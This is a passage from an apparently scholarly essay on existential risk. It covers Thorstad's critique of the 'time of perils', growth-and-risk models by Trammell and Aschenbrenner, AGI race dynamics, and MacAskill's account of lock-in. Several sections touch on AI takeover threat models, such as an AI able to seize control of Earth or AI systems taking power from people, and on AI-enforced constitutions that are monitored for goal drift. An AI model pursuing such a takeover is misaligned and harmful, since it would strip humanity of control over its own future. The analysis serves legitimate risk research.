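| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

So the period of danger has to be short, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century. For an even chance, it would have to average about seven in a hundred million.

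Thorstad disputes the claim that work on existential risk is worth astronomically more than, say, reducing poverty. He doesn't conclude that such work is worthless. A gain of 0.1v is equivalent to ten years of life for all of humanity, and some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

### Better detection and defence

Thorstad next argues that if risk is high today because people have invented powerful technologies, as the usual explanation holds, it should rise further as they invent more powerful ones. Defenders of the view that the danger is temporary need a reason to think that protection will catch up.

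Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, gave the most complete list of reasons to think the danger is temporary in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an online essay. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces it. He thinks it "quite likely" that the rate of catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Several of his reasons concern defence. Wealth and technology would protect people completely from natural disasters. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed. Local manufacturing would let an economy regrow after its supply chains broke.

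Some of the biological defences already exist in early forms. Ord describes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Laboratories could use it on waste water to detect an unknown pathogen spreading before anyone had symptoms. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps could clean the air in offices and schools. These methods work against pathogens that nobody has seen before and require little effort from the public. Ord says research on them helps defenders without helping attackers.

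That last advantage is not universal, as Thorstad shows with the example of asteroids. Full protection would require a way to deflect them, but the same technology could steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord himself thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Attackers are also gaining new tools. Ord expects language models to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen unless developers remove the models' ability to help.

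Defence also has to work against every large risk, not only the best understood one. If the new methods eliminated all the pandemic risk in Ord's estimate and nothing else changed, his total would fall from about 17% a century to about 13%. That would be a great achievement, but the remaining risk would still be too high to end the time of perils.

### Wiser institutions

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who can mature by acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Humanity might become more patient even if individuals did not, because institutions can have qualities that their members lack. Ord suggested to Fitch that the US Senate or the House of Lords could reserve seats for representatives of future generations. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats,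 he proposed at a seminar that the world start by spending 1% of its output on protection against existential risks.

Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such virtues should grow or how they would reduce the risk so much so quickly. He uses unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone on Earth instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so existential risk would matter to it at most twenty times as much. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth no more than 1.6v, according to the table above.

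This calculation leaves out how unity would reduce the danger that rivalry creates, as in Bostrom's Type-2a cases, since a united world would have no rival to arm against. But Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between the great powers might remove perhaps a tenth of this century's risk, much less than the time-of-perils view needs.

Patience looks even harder to achieve. Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments somewhat more patient, but he doubts that voters would keep a government far more patient than they were.

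Covid-19 tested this hope. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite people, and for a few months it partly did, before they divided along the usual national and political lines. Many people working on biosecurity had expected governments to spend heavily on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but Ord found even the initial spending disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Scientists, however, had several vaccines ready within a year, although experts had predicted it would take at least two years. In this case technology improved faster than institutions, which fits Ord's diagnosis better than it fits his hope.

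### Settlement beyond Earth

Parfit mentioned that our descendants could spread through the galaxy, and Sagan thought that living in space would help humanity survive both foreseeable and unforeseeable disasters. Ćirković, who wants to map dangerous technologies in advance, has gone further and called space settlement the only viable route to long-term survival.

A second planet would be excellent protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, since such disasters are very unlikely to happen on both planets in quick succession. Thorstad objects that people who think the present risk is high attribute little of it to nature. On Ord's figures, removing every natural risk would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to take control of Earth would probably also be able to deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people able to kill everyone on Earth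 with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet.

Distance would help more once people had settled other stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlers many light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading towards them. But Thorstad expects settling other stars to take many millennia, and at a risk of 20% a century, humanity would almost certainly have died out by then. Some writers also think that settling space would add to the danger by giving rival powers more to fight over. Matthew Rendall disputes Thorstad's reasoning about space and, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that Thorstad's broader challenge to concern for the far future fails.

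A self-sufficient Mars colony could still help modestly, since it might survive a nuclear war or a pathogen that attackers never meant to send there. But to end the time of perils, it would have to survive nearly everything that could destroy the Earth's population, including deliberate acts.

### Safe advanced AI

Shulman's last two reasons depend on AI. AI systems that share human goals could block those that don't and help protect against many other dangers. They could also keep policies stable for a very long time, for example by enforcing a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to move between unstable arrangements until it settles into a stable one.

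This could make the period of danger short and the risk afterwards very low. It addresses pathogens, weapons and rivalry together, and does not require people to become much wiser. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets the argument aside, saying that it raises questions too difficult for one paper. He therefore shows that the other common reasons for the time-of-perils view are weak, but not that the view is false.

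This argument relies on AI to end the danger, but AI accounts for about three-fifths of the total risk in Ord's estimate. AI would help only if people first learned to build it safely, and the danger could be greatest before they did. Permanent enforcement could also make a bad policy as lasting as a good one, which is why some writers fear lock-in more than extinction. Nobody has operated a system like the one Shulman describes, so the case for the time of perils depends heavily on a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist.

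Another argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that societies buy more safety as they grow richer. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments that risk will later fall, though he doubts it too.

### Whether a temporary peak is a strange thing to expect

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict that the risk will fall. A defender can reply that every account of a high present risk is surprising. The risk cannot always have been high, because at 20% a century the chance of surviving the last hundred centuries would have been about one in five billion. So anyone who thinks the risk is high now must accept that it rose sharply not long ago, and the remaining question is whether it will stay high or come back down.

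A temporary peak in danger does not look especially odd, since many dangers in a person's life are temporary too. Someone with a serious infection has a high risk of death for a few weeks and, if they recover, a much lower one afterwards. Hardly anyone faces a one in five chance of death in every period of a long life. Someone who fell asleep today and woke in the forty-first century might not expect the world to be as dangerous as it is now.

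That thought experiment is less helpful than it seems, because the sleeper wakes only if the world has survived. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, and that it never changes. The average risk is about 10%. After ten centuries of survival, the high figure would look much less likely, and the average would be about 2%. The estimated risk would have fallen by four-fifths even though nothing had become safer, much as Ord's fears fell when climate estimates were revised, though the climate itself had not changed.

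Other patterns are at least as natural as a single peak. If large changes in risk are rare, the present level will most likely persist. If risk follows the growth of technology, it should keep rising. It might also rise and fall repeatedly, which would mean many times of perils. A limit to invention could eventually bring the risk down, because a civilisation that had discovered everything important would face no more transition risk. It would still face the state risk from everything it had learned to make.

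So it would be unreasonable to treat a temporary peak as wildly improbable just because nobody has proved that one is coming. But Thorstad only needs to cast doubt on the narrower claim that the peak will last just a few centuries and give way to a risk hundreds of times lower. The comparison with illness supports the idea that risk will return to roughly its old level, but it does not show how soon.

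### How high and how short the danger must be

The two sides largely agree on what would make the present urgent. In Thorstad's model, a high risk makes protection more valuable if the danger will end soon, but can make it less valuable if the danger will last. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the later risk is 0.1%.

| Risk per century during the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
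|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0v | 1.4v |
| 5% | 4.8v | 1.9v |
| 20% | 16v | 0.4v |

Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, they should spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to make their remaining time as pleasant as possible.

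A higher risk matters here because there is more of it to remove. Removing one percentage point is worth about 8v if the risk is 20% for two centuries, and about 9.8v if it is 2%. So pessimism about this century strengthens the case for urgency only if there are also opportunities to reduce the risk by more percentage points.

Nobody knows how long the danger will last, which gives defenders another reply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will never end. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v on average, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Even with a 1% chance of a short danger, the cut would be worth 1.7v. To bring the figure close to 0.1v, Thorstad would have to put the chance of a short danger well below one in a thousand, and his objections to the usual reasons for expecting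 one do not justify so much confidence. But the average relies on a small chance of a very large gain, and some philosophers distrust decisions based on such chances.

Take again the two worlds in which the risk is either 20% or 0.1% forever. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in each world, so it is also worth 0.1v on average. It is easy to get 5v instead by multiplying a tenth of the average risk, which is one percentage point, by the average value of the future, which is about 500v. That calculation is wrong because most of the risk that could be removed is in the dangerous world, where there is little future to save, while the long future is in the safe world, where there is hardly any risk to remove. The larger figure would be justified only if the high risk and the long future belonged to the same world.

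## The view that faster progress can lower the total risk

If people will be safe only once they have better technology, or more money to spend on protection, then reaching that point sooner might reduce the total danger. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." In the economic model behind this claim, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Aschenbrenner also found that, under less favourable assumptions, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

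Aschenbrenner later developed a new model with the economist Philip Trammell. They conclude that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome faster technological progress, even when it is dangerous in the short run. They mean faster progress in technology as a whole, not in one dangerous field alone. They do not oppose regulation, and in their model growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

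### Less time at each dangerous level

The simplest version leaves out policy. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. A level of technology includes both dangers and protections, such as the ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to make vaccines against them.

Cumulative risk is normally a sum over time. But if technology passes through every level exactly once, the same total can be found by adding up the risk at each level. That risk is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there, and the time is one divided by the speed of progress, Ȧ:

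X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so roughly halves the risk. Suppose that a stretch of technological development takes a hundred years and carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total chance of catastrophe is 9.5%, but it falls to 4.9% at twice the speed.

If more dangerous technology lies ahead, acceleration makes the hazard rise faster, so people living through it might think it was making them less safe. But they would have had to go through those levels of hazard anyway, and now they get through them sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again.

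If the hazard never falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard, X, to be finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. If A grows by the same amount every year, X is infinite, but if A grows by the same percentage every year, X is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain.

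The argument concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If one is bound to happen eventually, faster progress could bring it forward by centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that someone concerned mainly with the near future could therefore have good reason to slow down. The simple version of the argument also gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe.

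### Why richer societies might buy more safety

To supply a reason, the full model adds policy. The technology level A is now the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Because α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless society gives up a larger share of its output. Because β is greater than α, society can reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption the same and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling A doubles the hazard, but halving x cuts it to a quarter, so overall the hazard halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater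 than 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

An imaginary planner chooses x to make people as well off as possible, with an ordinary economic discount rate and no special concern for the distant future. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is less valuable, so the planner accepts every new technology and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and pollution follows the same pattern in earlier models.

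In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough, which requires γ to be greater than 1. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, whereas if γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being approaches a ceiling.

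The best policy balances what society gains from its last 1% of consumption against what it gains from a 1% cut in the hazard. The gain from consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the gain from safety is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. When γ is greater than 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard must also shrink towards zero. When γ is less than 1, the value of the future keeps growing in step with C^(1−γ), so the hazard settles at a constant level. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for X to be finite.

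Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation in which γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, and the hazard peaks about a hundred years later. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see on a graph, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

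After the peak, the hazard falls slowly. In the long run, it falls by 0.4% a year while consumption grows by 0.8%. At that rate, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve and more than a thousand to fall a hundredfold. The simulation therefore supports the idea that the danger is temporary, but not the stronger claim, which Thorstad challenged, that it will end within a few centuries.

Safety may be cheaper than the simulation assumes. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06% of the world's consumption in that time, would remove at least a twentieth of that decade's existential risk. β would then be at least 87 instead of 2, and the hazard would eventually fall by nearly 1% a year. But those last two figures extrapolate a long way from one estimate about the first few hundred billion dollars, and Trammell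 and Aschenbrenner use that estimate only as evidence that safety spending has diminishing returns.

In the model, expecting growth also makes a planner more careful straight away, because the planner has more to lose. But growth must be fast enough to give society a chance of surviving forever. With the simulation's values, society would not have that chance if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time, even though it would get steadily richer and safer.

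### When safety keeps to its own timetable

The case for acceleration is much weaker if dangerous technology speeds up and safety does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample. The hazard is again technology multiplied by a policy factor, δ = Ax, but now x follows a fixed timetable, x = 1/(1 + t)². Safety measures improve every year, however fast or slowly technology advances. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the cumulative risk is

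X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt

which is 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Growth of dangerous technology (k) | Cumulative risk X | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from 14% to zero. Stagnation, which was fatal in the simple model, is now the safest choice, because safety keeps improving even without growth.

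Real protection probably falls between the two cases. A vaccine may come sooner if biology advances faster, and a richer government can afford more laboratories. But a treaty might take ten years to negotiate no matter how quickly the technology it covers develops. If dangerous technology arrives five years earlier and the treaty does not, people spend five more years without the treaty's protection. So the general case for growth does not show that speeding up one particular field would be safe.

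A delay can also help if people use the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research to improve its systems and research to make them safe. Slowing down by itself only adds state risk, but the company could spend the first months on safety research alone and then follow its original development plan. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

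In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A version of the delayed plan reduces the chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The benefit depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would only add to the risk.

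### When the danger comes from new discoveries

The models so far mostly concern state risk. Faster progress does less to reduce transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term, Ȧ^ζ, that makes the hazard rise with the speed of progress. With policy fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, so speed has no effect on the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. This might happen if hurried laboratories make more mistakes or inspectors cannot keep up. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk. Slowing down only postpones the risk of a dangerous discovery, whereas stopping before the discovery avoids that risk.

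A good policy response makes it more likely that speed will help, because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Waste-water monitoring can detect a leak from any of ten laboratories about as cheaply as from one, so it is better value when all ten are working at once. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, faster progress lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates the saving from shared safety measures, since some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

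In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be an upper limit when experiments become disproportionately riskier at higher speeds, but the safest rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

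A small example shows how the two kinds of risk work in opposite directions. Suppose that moving from one level of technology to another takes twenty years at the present speed, with a hazard of 0.5% a year and ζ equal to 2. New discoveries cause four-fifths of the hazard in one world, while existing technology causes four-fifths of it in the other.

| Speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe if discoveries cause most of the risk | If existing technology causes most of it |
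|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 9.5% | 28% |
| Half | 7.7% | 16% |
| Present speed | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Double | 16% | 7.7% |
| Four times | 28% | 9.5% |

Both worlds face the same danger today, but one should halve its rate of progress and the other should double it. The safest rate can be above zero and still be slower than the present one, so 2PM's conclusion that waiting does not eliminate risk and that risk is instead "outrun" doesn't follow.

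### Whether to stop at some level of technology

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue with rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He treats the danger as a transition risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe his model, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same risk however quickly it comes, and standing still is safe. The total risk therefore depends on the level at which technology stops advancing, not on the speed of progress. If γ is greater than 1, the planner stops at some finite level.

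The planner stops because well-being has a ceiling, while extinction would end it entirely. The next table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking to become richer. It assumes that people value a year of life as much as four years of consumption, roughly the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day, and that consumption would otherwise stay where it is.

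| γ | To double consumption | To multiply it by 100 | For unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 54% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1.5 | 13% | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 11% |

With γ at 2, people who had already accepted an 11% risk to double their consumption would not accept 21% for any amount of wealth. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article that summarises Jones's results, he makes an exception for AI that would lengthen people's lives, because additional years do not lose their value the way additional consumption does. Someone who cared only about living as many years as possible would accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their remaining lifespan. That reasoning leaves out everyone not yet born, who would lose their whole lives if the gamble failed.

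Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious conclusion about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. They find that a typical person weighing the benefits against the risk of extinction would devote substantial resources to reducing that risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop such AI. They infer that current global spending on AI safety is far too low.

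These results conflict with the case for growth less than they seem to. In all of these models, people value survival more highly, relative to consumption, as they grow richer. But Jones's planner can stay safe by stopping development, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model the dangerous technology already exists, so stopping would not remove the risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large today's state risk is compared with the transition risk still to come. If existing nuclear weapons and pathogens carry a tiny risk and the next generation of AI carries a large one, Jones's model is the better guide to AI.

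*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, discusses how a society that grows richer will eventually "pivot to safety", accepting slower growth for better odds of survival. Standard economic models predict this, and it seems to fit the data. The paper takes this as a reason to consider seriously whether safety deserves more attention than faster growth, other things being equal. It also calls Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration counter-intuitive, because a larger economy faces more risk each year but may spend fewer years in danger.

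Someone who expects a richer world to spend more on safety could therefore try either to make the world richer or to persuade it to spend more now. The second course looks far cheaper if Shulman and Thornley are roughly right. They expect $400 billion to remove at least 0.1 percentage points of risk, while the ten-year leap in the simulation, which makes the economy 22% larger, removes about 0.7 points. Growth has other benefits, and a government could pursue both, but one whose main aim was survival would probably start with the safety measures.

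### Rival countries and companies

All of these arguments about policy assume that somebody makes sensible decisions for the whole world. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner's original paper treats safety policy as a single collective decision, in which humanity weighs consumption against danger. He thinks this assumes the problem is already solved, because in practice governments compete with one another, and a company that develops something dangerous keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk.

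Suppose the planner in the simulation counted only a twentieth of the benefit of safety, as one of twenty equal countries might if it cared only about its own people. By a rough calculation, with everything else unchanged, the hazard would peak about a century later, at around 1.5% a year instead of just under 0.2%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to roughly 2%.

Even with selfish policymakers, faster growth would lower the risk in that world, because they would still spend more on safety as they got richer, though far too little and too late. Faster growth raises the risk only if it increases the danger without bringing enough extra safety, as in the counterexample with a fixed timetable.

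Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments do much too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. But they think slowing technology would lower the total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching safer policies sooner. This is a fair reply to the claim that governments respond slowly, but it is less convincing if rivalry breaks the link between wealth and safety altogether.

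*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Above a certain market size, companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner becomes more careful as its resources grow, but a company in a race may have to spend the extra resources on staying ahead.

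Regulation could restore some of the missing caution. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that does not bear the full harm from its technology, or that gains more than its share of the benefits. People learn how dangerous the technology is partly by expanding its use, which is irreversible, and partly by waiting. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. The regulator caps how far the company can expand the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Society does not lose if the company stays below the cap, because a company that is more eager than society to expand holds back only for a good reason.

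The speed limit is a remedy for one reckless company when a regulator can enforce it. No such regulator exists when the developers are rival states, and a government may worry that limiting its own companies only lets another country get ahead.

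## The view that early choices will fix the long-term future

A civilisation could survive every dangerous technology and still lose most of its options, for example because one government gained permanent control of the world. The models of growth and risk would count that future as a success because humanity survives. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill argues that people alive today are fairly likely to see events whose effects last about as long as civilisation does.

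If he is right, preventing extinction is only part of the problem. Suppose, using figures from another Forethought essay, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the survivors would achieve, on average, a tenth of what they could. The future is then worth 8% of its potential. Removing every risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, while doubling how well the survivors do would raise it to 16%. But people today can improve how well the survivors do only if their choices have lasting effects on how the survivors live.

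### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. Suppose ten constitutions each have a 10% chance of governing the world in a million years, and after a war one of them has a 90% chance. The war has locked in that constitution, even if it doesn't come into force for another century.

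MacAskill finds problems with two simpler definitions of lock-in. If it means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes the case of a ruler who could change the laws but never wants to, which MacAskill thinks is one of the main cases to worry about. If it means any state that lasts, then what counts as lock-in depends on how loosely one describes the state. A free and happy society that survived for thousands of years might count, while one stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts might not.

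He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because there is no clear threshold at which a fall in uncertainty counts as lock-in. He has also found that "lock-in" confuses readers and can make them underestimate what they could achieve by changing the world's direction. To qualify as persistent path-dependence, an effect must be one that could easily have been otherwise, is likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. One example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but the far future could still be better or worse because of who won.

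### How people could control the distant future

Rulers have never had much control over what happened after their deaths. They could not choose the values of the next generation, and the institutions they left behind soon served other people's purposes. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove each of these limits. He assumes that people are reasonably likely to build AGI within our lifetimes, and that AGI would then speed up invention enough to produce the other technologies needed within years or decades.

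With AGI, a dominant government could automate the enforcement of a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it. The government would then put that system in charge of the country, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution, refer disputes to the system and stop anyone from building disloyal robots. It would store copies of the original system in several places, in case an accident or an enemy destroyed one. Officials or machines could reload the original to check whether the working systems' goals had drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

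Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify how the other's machines worked. The method could also protect an open society, since a constitution can include rules for amending it.

Very long lives would give rulers more direct control. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, but it would not let a ruler copy himself.

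Rulers could preserve their values exactly after their deaths if they could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been built to approve of the regime. A democracy could have a milder form of the same problem. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents would end it by giving their children exactly the accepted morality of the day.

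People might also make their own beliefs and values permanent. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some preferences would be self-sustaining. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, would have no reason to reverse the change. Small differences in what people chose to alter first could therefore lead to large differences in what they ended up believing.

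### Why there might be fewer disruptions

Even an immortal ruler could lose power to an invention, a natural disaster or a foreign army. MacAskill thinks these disruptions may also become rarer. If scientists eventually discovered nearly everything that can be discovered, no new technology would upset the existing order. Long before then, better forecasts could help governments avoid mistakes and prepare for floods and epidemics.

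A world government, or one country far stronger than all the others, would have no serious rival to force it to change. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or think carefully about what to do with it. But he considers both unlikely, partly because a dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. He also thinks people who seize power on that scale are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

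The distribution of power could also become fixed without a single ruler, if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer. In the past, defensive advantages such as castles and trenches lasted only until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that whoever settled a star system could hold it indefinitely. Attackers would have to move resources across many light years, in view of the defenders, and aim using years-old information about where their targets were. Defenders could surround the system with dust, which would cause nuclear explosions on any ship that hit it at close to the speed of light.

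If settlers could keep whatever stars they reached first, the initial division might be close to final, and the groups that were strongest when settlement began would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill writes in a Forethought footnote that secure borders alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

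A government could start to lock in its power before it had all of these technologies. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If they can keep doing this, they have reached "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to stop them could come at the beginning, decades before anyone had the means to rule indefinitely.

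Being "fairly sure" of keeping power is not quite enough to fix the long-term future. The table compares three governments, each with a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade. The first faces the same risk every decade. The second faces the same risk every term, but each term is twice as long as the one before. The third also has terms that double in length, but its risk halves with each term.

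| Time in power | 10% risk every decade | 10% risk every term | Risk halves every term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 years | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| About 10,000 years | Almost 0% | 35% | 81% |
| About 10 million years | Almost 0% | 12% | 81% |
| About 1.3 billion years | Almost 0% | 6% | 81% |

The middle government is certain to fall eventually because its hazard rate declines only in proportion to 1/t, which was also too slow in the growth models. But a 6% chance of ruling for over a billion years would still matter a great deal, so MacAskill's argument does not depend on permanent rule.

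He also gives a more hopeful example. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the far future in a direction they wanted, without knowing how it would happen.

MacAskill thinks that once people can entrench their values, some will try. Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. Both cases show how strong the motive is, but the English one also shows how quickly a successor could reverse a policy.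 Long lives and designed successors would prevent such reversals.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. If the future now has even odds of being very good or worthless, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would typically put the chance of the good outcome at about 79% or about 21%.

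On MacAskill's estimate, the next few decades would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, but a third is still a large share for one century out of perhaps millions. The estimate is hard to reconcile with his 2020 argument that people today do not live at the hinge of history, unless some later century will settle even more.

The figure is his own judgement and isn't calculated from a model. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast, will begin within ten years. Even if those forecasts are right, they only cover when the technology will arrive, not how likely anyone is to use it to fix the future.

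### Losing control without deciding to

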